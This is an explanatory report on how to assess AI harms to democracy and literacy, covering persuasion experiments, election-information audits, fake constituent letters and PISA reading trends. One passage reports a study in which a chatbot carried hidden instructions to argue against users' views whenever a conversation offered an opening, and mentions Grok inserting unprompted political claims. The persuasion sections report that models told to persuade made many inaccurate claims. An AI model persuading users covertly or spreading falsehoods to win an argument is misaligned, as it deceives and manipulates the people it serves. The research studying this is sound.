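In a randomised experiment, researchers let chance decide who uses the chatbot, so the two groups differ on average only in whether they use it. This gives the best evidence of the average effect on a user. To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point shift in votes, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group. But an experiment usually lasts days or weeks, and volunteers who talk to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to may behave differently at home. The experiment also misses effects on people outside it. For example, it cannot show whether a homework room closes unless the researchers assign whole schools instead of single pupils.

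Natural experiments use an event that separates people in a way researchers did not plan. In spring 2023, for instance, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Researchers can compare an affected place before and during such an interruption, using unaffected places as a check. One advantage is that people are behaving normally. But some Italians bypassed the block, and four weeks, though long enough to affect how people work, is far too short to affect a country's literacy.

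A time series, such as yearly reading scores or turnout, covers the whole population and can run for decades. It can show that something changed and roughly when. It is weak evidence about the cause, because phone use and school budgets may have changed at the same time, and a pandemic may have begun. It is also too coarse to detect small effects. To estimate a vote share to within 0.03 points, pollsters would need a random sample of more than 10 million people, which is everybody in the fictitious election. The official count is exact, but it does not show how people would have voted without the chatbot.

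For most receivers, an assessor will have to multiply the average effect from experiments by the exposure from usage records, then check whether the result is at least consistent with the time series.

### Common errors

- Taking a trend for an effect. If turnout falls in the year a chatbot becomes popular, an assessor should first check whether it also fell among people who do not use one.
- Reading "not detected" as "none". An experiment with 200 people in each group has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a result of "no significant difference" is compatible with the 3-point shift in the example, and with a shift three times as large.
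- Counting everyone who has an account as exposed. In the election above, this would multiply the estimate by ten, because only one user in ten discussed the vote.
- Using an effect that researchers measured minutes after a conversation as if it lasted until polling day.
- Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. The fiftieth essay a student hands over may do less to her writing than the first, or more, and only a study that follows the same students can show which.
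- Dismissing a result because the percentage is small. In an electorate of ten million, 0.03 points is 3,000 people.

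## Assessing harm to democracy

The first step in assessing harm to democracy is to divide democracy into parts. A few thousand changed votes affect the election result, but other parts can get worse without any vote changing. For example, a council might stop reading its letters because the clerks can no longer tell which ones come from residents. An assessor who records only whether democracy as a whole was harmed will miss this.

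### Five parts, and other ways to divide them

Each part needs a condition that can get better or worse.

1. Elections are fair when everyone with the right to vote can find out how to do it, can cast a vote and can rely on an honest count.
2. Influence is equal when nobody gets far more say than others through money or control of a technology.
3. Public debate is informed when people can find out what candidates and governments have done, and hear the case against their own side.
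4. Officials can hear citizens when real requests and complaints reach somebody who can act on them.
5. Results are accepted when the losing side goes along with a sound count. (Going along with a rigged one would be no improvement.)

Political theorists would divide democracy differently. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1940s, saw democracy as a competition among leaders for votes, which leaves little on the list except fair elections. The political scientist Robert Dahl required more, including that citizens control what gets onto the agenda. Deliberative theorists such as Jürgen Habermas put public debate first, because they think a vote has authority only if people have exchanged reasons beforehand. Liberal theorists would add courts and individual rights, which matter for some AI systems. If a police force uses facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest, none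 of the five conditions has clearly changed, but people may stop protesting. The assessor of such a system should add a row for rights.

### What national ratings measure

The best-known measurements of democracy come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. About 4,000 experts answer questions about countries they know, including how freely the press can criticise the government. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question. Some experts rate more strictly than others, so V-Dem also asks them to rate invented countries and uses those ratings to adjust for strictness. It publishes each score with a range of uncertainty.

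V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is their weighted average, and the other half is their product. A country that scores 0.9 on every component has an average of 0.9 and a product of 0.59, which gives an index of about 0.745. If its score for clean elections alone falls to 0.8, the index drops to about 0.70. The index includes the product because a failure in one component makes the others less valuable. For example, a free press does voters little good if officials stuff the ballot boxes.

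In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned how reliable expert ratings of democracy are. Experts had recorded a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng collected indicators that require less judgement, including how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. On average, these had hardly changed. One explanation they offered is that the experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps because the news was full of stories about democratic decline.

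Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues from V-Dem replied that countable facts leave out much of what makes a country democratic, and that they saw little sign of experts growing harsher. The first point is hard to dismiss, because a government that controls every television station has no need to jail journalists. A fall in the number jailed could therefore mean that the press is freer or that the government fully controls it. But Little and Meng were right to ask for a check on expert opinion, and anyone assessing AI faces the same choice on a smaller scale. They can easily count fake videos, which may not matter much, but someone has to judge the quality of public debate, which matters a great deal.

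Neither kind of national measure can isolate the effect of one AI system. V-Dem publishes one score per country per year, and a war, a recession or a new president can change it. Chatbots also reached most countries within months of each other, so there are few unaffected countries to compare with, and those differ in many other ways. The experts who rate a country usually disagree by far more than any plausible effect of one product. An expert who has read alarming articles about AI may also lower a rating because of them. National scores are useful for describing the country in which a system operates, but evidence about the system itself has to come from more direct measurements.

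### Persuasion when the conversation is guaranteed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI and political opinion. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults each rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position. Across 707 issues, a typical conversation moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. A chat with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

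The models were persuasive mainly because they made many factual claims in a conversation. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The settings that produced more claims also produced more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

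When the researchers told one model to make up its facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of saying so much. An assessor of public debate would still count it as harm, because people come away from the conversation with false claims.

Persuading people on a policy question is easier than persuading them on a presidential candidate. In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise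 psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in several countries and with several models. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

These numbers can go into the formula for population effects. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of AI as a source of election information, cites an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during Britain's 2024 general election. If all of them had talked to a chatbot as partisan as Lin's a month before polling day, average support would have moved by roughly 0.13 × 2.5 × ⅓, or 0.11 points. This assumption is generous, because nobody has shown that the main chatbots were campaigning for one side. The result is also in points of support rather than votes, and a voter whose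 support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other one.

A conversation with a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing, which meant entering a real name and email address on another website, rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had been unconvinced, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. An assessor who measures only opinions could therefore miss a system that gets one side's supporters to act.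 Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, so voter turnout might not rise as much.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a persuasive chatbot that had to wait for an opening in the conversation. Stealth persuasion is a realistic worry, because in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

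The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone spent four weeks getting used to it. Then, for eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive chat on the subject.

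| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 point (from −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (from 16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval. The hidden effect on attitudes was only just distinguishable from zero.

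One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even then 40% never encountered it. The 0.034 average already includes those people, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count their lack of exposure twice. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded.

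Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The open chat's effect was measured immediately, when it was strongest, whereas a hidden mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was about 0.10. That comparison isn't fully random, but it suggests that fading explains some, but not most, of the difference.

The participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot pushed harder would presumably put off more users. But the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and training a model to persuade or feeding it slanted sources might work better. The participants also knew they were in a study.

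Political conversations are rare outside the experiment too. Velez and colleagues report that in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the US midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, the user asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are the best available evidence on exposure, and they make large effects on the midterms from ordinary chatbot use unlikely.

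### Money, parties and equal influence

If chatbots make persuasion cheaper, rich campaigns may buy more of it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that an AI campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They judge the threat not yet substantial because campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily.

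Cheaper persuasion could also help a small party that can't afford television. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A foreign government or a crank could use the same technique, so cheaper persuasion could either increase or reduce equality.

Unequal influence can also arise without anyone paying for it. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots, when asked to match voters with parties, recommended two of the 15 far too often, as Tech Policy Press reports. This puts the other 13 at a disadvantage, whether or not any company favoured the two. The size of the disadvantage depends on how many voters asked chatbots and followed their advice, which the authority's test could not measure.

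### Answers about news and voting

Audits of chatbot answers, which measured different things, have produced error rates from zero to almost half. In the largest, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while 20% had major accuracy problems. A factually correct answer credited to the wrong newspaper counts towards the 45%, so that figure overstates how often people learn something false. Answers were also improving. ASIS International reports that the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37%.

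For the 2026 midterms there are several audits, and at first sight they contradict one another.

- States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* put routine questions about registration, dates and polling places to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Errors fell from 7–8% in autumn 2025 to none in 402 responses early in 2026.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots.
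- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead someone in a way that affected their ability to vote. In two answers the model Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

Questions about when to register are easier to answer than questions about what a candidate has done, which may explain much of the gap between the first two figures. The zero may reflect a change partway through the test, when Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims to get wrong. States United Democracy Center itself warns that accurate answers can be inadequate. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of answers about races for governor.

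A model's answer to an election question can also depend on who is asking. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) reported that the models were sensitive to steering. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that another MIT team, which studied the midterms, thought it too early to reach conclusions about bias or accuracy. Auditors mostly test from fresh accounts, so their results may not match the answers that real voters get.

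Foreign propaganda turned out to be a smaller problem than many expected. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and the chatbots handled them well. Some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution. These summaries also reach more people, since 60% of US adults say they read them and about half use chatbots.

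None of these audits tracked actual voters. To estimate harm from a 12% error rate, an assessor would need to know how many people asked, how many checked the answer elsewhere, and what they would have found without AI. A voter who once relied on a badly informed neighbour may be better off with the chatbot.

The errors may have little to do with falling trust in news, since most of the people who distrust the news do not get it from a chatbot. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) puts trust in news at 37%, the lowest since 2015, and the share of people who use chatbots for news at 10%.

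### Letters to officials

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether AI could fool legislators. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 members of US state legislatures. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. On three of the six issues, legislators were as likely to answer the AI's emails as the students'. On the other three, the reply rate for the AI's emails was lower by an average of 4 percentage points.

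A single person could probably pass for hundreds of constituents, and current models would do it better. But Kreps and Kriner measured replies, so their experiment doesn't show that a flood of invented letters changed any legislator's vote or made real constituents wait longer for an answer.

Fake letters are also older than chatbots. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments submitted to the US telecoms regulator's 2017 public consultation on internet rules were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million, using made-up names and simple software. An assessment that assumes all letters were genuine before AI would therefore exaggerate AI's effect. AI adds the ability to word each letter differently, which makes fakes harder to catch by looking for repeated text, the easiest way to spot them.

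The most likely harm may come from officials protecting themselves. If a legislator's staff start to ignore email altogether, this will most hurt people who lack the contacts to be heard another way. But a chatbot can also help someone who writes poorly state a complaint clearly, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the midterms used AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. Researchers have not compared these benefits with the harm.

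### Fakes and accepted results

Many people predicted a wave of convincing fakes in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding elections. Some did appear, including a phone call that a political consultant sent to voters two days before the New Hampshire primary, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive; a campaign might have used AI to translate a speech, for instance. They thought the deceivers in the other cases could usually have done the same thing cheaply without AI. Journalists assembled the collection from cases they noticed, so it can't show how common fakes were, and it would miss any that went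 undetected.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) draws on material from 12,977 candidates in US federal, state and local elections between 2023 and 2025, and reports that campaigns are using more AI, often without disclosing it. An assessor should count an undisclosed AI picture of a candidate shaking hands separately from a forged confession.

Fakes could also do damage by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss true stories as fake, an advantage called the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans by showing them real scandals, followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. Politicians regained some support by making this claim when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when people had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI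 video was common, so video may already offer less protection against such claims.

None of this shows that AI has made the losing side less willing to accept a sound election result. Politicians led the most famous recent refusal, after the 2020 US election, and AI had almost nothing to do with it.

### Experiments that found benefits

Benefits should also be assessed for size, duration and exposure. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to help small groups in Britain find common ground on subjects such as immigration. Each person wrote an opinion, the model drafted a statement for the whole group, people criticised it, and the model revised it. The study, published in *Science* in 2024, had 5,734 participants. They preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together afterwards. The model gave weight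 to dissenters' criticisms in its statements. This matters because a group can also reach agreement by ignoring its minority.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a heated political chat an AI assistant that suggested better-worded messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy, which is arguably the best part of the result, because nobody gained influence over anybody else.

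AI has also improved what voters know. In three experiments, nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party allegiance discussed their priorities with a voting-advice chatbot and learned a great deal about where the parties stood (Macdonald, 2026). AI may also make voters more willing to accept election results. In August 2024, Mitchell Linegar and colleagues gave American voters an AI-written warning about common election rumours. Belief in the rumours fell for at least a week among supporters of both parties, and confidence in the election rose.

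Researchers arranged all these conversations too. If the rarity of political chats is a reason to doubt that chatbots are swinging elections, it is equally a reason to doubt that they are informing young people or reconciling opponents on any scale. A government or broadcaster could create the exposure that ordinary use lacks by putting such a tool in front of millions of people.

### Whether AI weakens institutions by working well

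In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI systems damage courts, universities and the press even when they work as their makers intended, and that the search for errors and fakes misses this main danger. They argue that institutions work because the people in them learn a craft, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. In their view, AI interferes with this in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over a task stop learning how to do it. It cuts decision-making short by producing an answer before anyone has disputed the question. And it isolates people, who ask the machine instead of a colleague.

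For example, a local newspaper editor might start using accurate AI summaries of council meetings. The junior reporter who used to attend would stop going, so she would never learn which councillor avoids which subject. After five years, the paper could have nobody who would recognise a scandal, even though an audit of the summaries would find nothing wrong.

The mechanism is plausible, and it matches the route in which people give up activities that AI replaces. But Hartzog and Silbey go well beyond it when they conclude that current AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions. They describe the ability to adapt as the great strength of institutions, and the editor in the example could adapt by sending the reporter to the meeting anyway and using the time saved for interviews. Whether most editors will do so depends on budgets as much as on AI. An assessor could test the argument by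 counting how many juniors an institution trains, how often staff overrule the AI system, and how many people could still do the work if it failed.

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that civic life depends on roles, responsibilities, relationships and purposes, and that AI systems represent these internally only as words. For example, a pupil, a teacher and a principal have different duties after a fight at school, and a model that does not account for these differences will give all three much the same advice.

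The test of this claim used representation engineering. The researcher gives a model contrasting examples of an idea, finds the pattern of internal activity that separates them, and measures how strongly that pattern appears in other situations. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored −0.047. In a newer model, honesty rose to 0.905, but the civic measures did not improve.

The striking contrast comes from tests of three small models that date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind the ones people now use. The honesty score also comes from a concept that developers train for. Most importantly, a weak internal pattern does not show that a model gives bad advice or that anyone becomes a worse citizen by taking it. A more direct test would be to ask current chatbots the pupil's, the teacher's and the principal's questions and have experienced teachers judge the answers.

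Other researchers think the general alarm is overstated. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that votes are hard to change by any method, that most people see little misinformation, and that those who seek it out already had plenty, so more misinformation has less effect than one would expect. They also think that attention to AI distracts from politicians who attack elections directly.

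The evidence so far mostly supports them on fakes and persuasion, and the eight-week experiment is especially strong support. Their case is less reassuring about the future because exposure keeps growing. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. Their case also doesn't address Hartzog and Silbey's example of a newspaper that loses its expertise without anyone being misinformed.

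### A filled-in assessment

The system assessed here is general-purpose chatbots as a group, as used by the public during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The baseline is the same campaign with ordinary search engines and news. Evidence from other countries and years fills some gaps, but it deserves less confidence.

| Part | Route | Indicator | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair elections | Changed users: wrong or missing instructions on how to vote | Share of answers that could cost someone a vote | 12% in ISD's audit; no factual errors in the States United test, but many incomplete answers | High that bad answers occur; low on how many people failed to vote |
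| Equal influence | Changed users: arguments that favour one side | Shift in opinion towards the side the chatbot argues for | Large after one open conversation, about a tenth as large after eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Moderate that hidden instructions do little; low for models trained to persuade |
| Informed public debate | Changed users: false or badly sourced claims, or better knowledge | Error rates in answers; voters' scores on factual questions | Frequent errors, becoming rarer; knowledge gains from a purpose-built chatbot | High that answers contain errors; low on whether voters know more or less overall |
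| Officials who can hear citizens | Action on outside institutions; changed expectations | Reply rates to real constituents | Legislators answered AI letters almost as often as human ones in 2020 | Moderate that AI letters pass as real; very low that citizens have lost access |
| Accepted results | Changed expectations | Losing voters' trust in a sound count | No measured fall due to AI; AI-written warnings raised confidence for a short time | Low in either direction |

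The slower weakening that Hartzog and Silbey describe could affect every row, but one campaign is too short a period to detect it. It belongs in a note beside the table, with the indicators that would reveal it and a date for checking them.

The table has no overall score because averaging the five rows would hide both the gains and the losses. The rows also call for different responses. A company can fix a wrong polling date the same day, and linking to the official election website would help with most of the incomplete answers. For the fourth row, the next step is to find out whether legislators' offices are answering real people more slowly than they did in 2022, which someone could check in the offices' own records.

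## Assessing harm to literacy

Literacy is easier to measure than democracy because many countries have tested reading for decades. Literacy here means how well a population can read and write without help. School marks measure this poorly because a chatbot can improve the work a student hands in without making the student better at reading or writing. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* describes research in which general-purpose AI tools may have raised the quality of written work but not exam results.

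Skill with computers or AI is also separate from literacy. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested 15-year-olds on solving problems with digital tools. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports a correlation of 0.69 between these scores and reading scores, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. So a student can be good at getting answers from a machine and still misread a tenancy agreement.

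### Semantic capital and semantic decay

The audit framework that names literacy as a receiver also includes a question about "semantic decay", a term based on Floridi's idea of semantic capital. *Semantic Capital* (Floridi, 2018) defines this as any content that makes a person better able to give things meaning and make sense of them. The content can be a language, a scientific theory or a song, and it need not be true. For example, a child who grew up on Robin Hood may find a forest reassuring, while one who grew up on Little Red Riding Hood may expect monsters there.

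Floridi uses a scene from Shakespeare to distinguish meaning from sense. Juliet tells her father that she is thankful for the marriage he has arranged but not proud of it. He understands the words but can't fit them into his idea of how a daughter behaves.

Lies and propaganda can destroy semantic capital. It can also lose value by being unproductive, underused or misused, or by depreciating over time. Floridi's remedy for depreciation is education, and he also thought AI might help people use the semantic capital they already have.

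By this definition, literacy is more a way of acquiring semantic capital than a form of it. A girl who can read gains no semantic capital from a novel until she reads it. If students stopped reading anything long, they could therefore lose semantic capital while keeping their reading ability, and a reading test would not measure that loss.

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* uses the term in two senses. Criterion 10.1 gives Floridi's definition, which is about content. Criterion 16.1, on decay, covers the risk that nudging may in the long term weaken a child's skills, such as decision-making, comprehension or the ability to read what is on the screen. The second sense is more useful for assessing literacy because a company can test skills.

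For criterion 16.1, Ganapini and Panai want a risk assessment and other documents as evidence, but no test of any child. However, criteria 15.5 and 15.6 cover whether the company has assessed users' understanding and language ability, which the guidance says to do at registration. A company that repeated this assessment a year later, and also gave it to similar children who did not use the product, would have evidence about whether those abilities decay with use. Ganapini and Panai do not suggest this, and they warn that even the first assessment involves a trade-off with privacy.

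### What the surveys measure

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, compares the method to an opinion poll, since these students represent about 33 million others of their age. Schleicher (2026), in *Insights and Interpretations*, notes that students do not revise for the test and that it does not affect their grades. They therefore have little reason to cheat or to make an effort.

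The average reading score across OECD countries was 461 in 2025, 14 points lower than in 2022 and the lowest since PISA began. OECD (2026) puts the fall since 2015 at 28 points and equates it to about a year and a half of learning. That conversion is rough because students of this age gain about 20 points a year on average, but estimates range from about 10 in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom. In its chapter on performance, the OECD warns against applying one figure everywhere.

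The OECD assesses adults aged 16 to 65 through its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). About 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies took part in the latest round, in 2022 and 2023. Among countries with comparable results, literacy had risen only in Finland and Denmark over roughly the previous decade.

National tests can check international ones. US reading scores fell by 14 points in PISA between 2022 and 2025, and The Pulse of NH's *US students’ reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (2026) notes that fourth- and eighth-graders also did worse on the national test in 2024. The check is useful because many American schools gave incomplete responses to PISA, and Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the OECD could not rule out bias in the US results or determine its direction.

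PISA and PIAAC do not test writing, and the latest published writing results from the US national assessment are from 2011. This is a serious gap for anyone assessing a homework chatbot, since drafting essays is one of the main things students use it for.

A lower score may also mean that students tried less hard. In most countries, students reported making less effort on PISA in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. In a test of how quickly and accurately they could judge simple sentences, the share who answered fast and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. (OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives 9% for what it calls "hasty reading".)

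Tiredness does not seem to explain the decline in reading scores. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares students who took the reading test in the first hour with those who took it in the second. In most countries, the fall since 2018 was, if anything, larger among those who took it first. Fewer students than before also gave the same answer to every item in a questionnaire that contained contradictory statements.

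### What had fallen before chatbots spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after students had taken that year's PISA tests. About 14 of the 28 points that OECD countries lost in reading between 2015 and 2025 were lost before any student could have used it. Reading scores had been falling since a peak around 2012. Most of the decline that PIAAC recorded among adults must likewise have other causes, because the interviews began before ChatGPT was released and ended within a year of its release.

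Students also started using chatbots at different times. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of US teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* gives 54% for the latest survey, which asked about chatbots in general. Many of the 15-year-olds who took PISA in 2025 had probably used AI for only a year or two of their schooling.

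None of this rules out AI as a cause of the more recent decline, which was faster. Reading scores fell by about 2 points a year between 2015 and 2022 and by nearly 5 points a year after that. At the earlier rate, they would have fallen 6 points since 2022, 8 fewer than they did. AI could account for some of those 8 points, but so could the pandemic's after-effects, social media and missed school. The share of fourth-graders absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. AI could also have lowered scores by more than 8 points if improvements elsewhere in schools offset part of the loss.

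Comparing countries gives little support to the idea that chatbots are the main cause of falling reading scores. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* identifies Japan and Estonia as high-scoring systems where students use AI less for schoolwork, and contrasts them with Korea and Singapore. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, compared with 15 in Korea and only 8 in Singapore. Four countries are too few to settle the question, but if chatbots were the main cause, scores in Japan and Estonia should have fallen noticeably less than the OECD average of 14 points.

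By contrast, a comparison of richer and poorer students suggests that AI may harm literacy. Reading scores fell by 20 points among socio-economically advantaged students, who use AI more often, and by 4 among disadvantaged ones. But the same pattern would appear if advantaged students had given up reading books for pleasure, since disadvantaged students may never have read for pleasure as much.

*Student performance in PISA 2025* discusses possible causes at length, including shorter attention, disorderly classrooms, changed reading habits and absence, but does not mention chatbots. Some news coverage has added AI to the causes. *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low*, for example, lists the use of AI in education among the factors the OECD links to the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, the education professor Enric Prats says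 it "may well be true" that screens and AI are to blame, but he worries more about adults who read badly and set children a poor example.

### Comparing students who use AI with those who do not

The PISA 2025 figure most likely to appear in an argument about AI is a 28-point gap in science scores. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never use AI to draft written assignments scored 509, while those who do so daily or almost daily scored 481. The OECD's chapter on AI use compares that use with science results, not reading results, so even as a correlation the gap is only indirect evidence about literacy.

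The gap also depends on what students use AI for. Non-users score around 20 points higher than students who use it to summarise, draft or do research. But students who use it about weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as non-users of similar background.

Students who avoid AI score higher even though they tend to come from poorer homes, so family background does not explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that students who already struggle with writing ask a chatbot to do it for them. The OECD says the gap may reflect who uses AI and how, and does not necessarily mean that AI lowers scores.

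The national averages offer a rough check. If using AI for such tasks lowered each user's score by 20 points, and half of all students used it this way by 2025, the average science score should have fallen by 10 points after 2022. It fell by 3, too little to distinguish from no change. Something else might have raised scores over that period, but most of the 20-point gap probably reflects which students choose to use AI.

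### What experiments have found

Randomised experiments avoid that problem. Many of them concern mathematics or programming, however, and say something about literacy only by analogy.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known study. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four sessions and then took exams without help. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor based on the same model, which had teachers' hints and instructions not to give away the answer. During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exams, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used neither, and students who had used the tutor did about the same as those who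 had used neither.

An assessor who saw only the practice scores would have reported a large benefit from both tools, but the exams showed no lasting benefit from either. These details are easily lost in retelling. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports that students who had used AI did up to 17% worse than peers who never had it. That figure probably comes from the same trial, but the wording makes it sound like a result about students in general.

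Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar in programming. Software engineers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI scored 17 points lower out of 100 on a quiz afterwards than those who learned without it, and did not finish significantly faster. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. When they later worked without AI, those who had asked for its help got 3.42 items right a minute, while those who had not asked got 3.86. This result is weaker evidence, because the people who asked for help may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

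Trials on writing are closer to literacy, but their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Those with ChatGPT also checked their own work less, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters either with an AI tool or alone. Those who practised with AI made less effort but wrote better letters in a later test without it, by 0.40 standard deviations. The advantage remained a day later.

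In a further experiment, people who saw an AI-written letter but couldn't edit it improved as much as those who practised with the tool. The benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example, which a textbook could also supply. Cover letters are also short and formulaic, so people can learn most of what there is to know about them from a good example. They may learn much less from one about how to argue a case over five pages.

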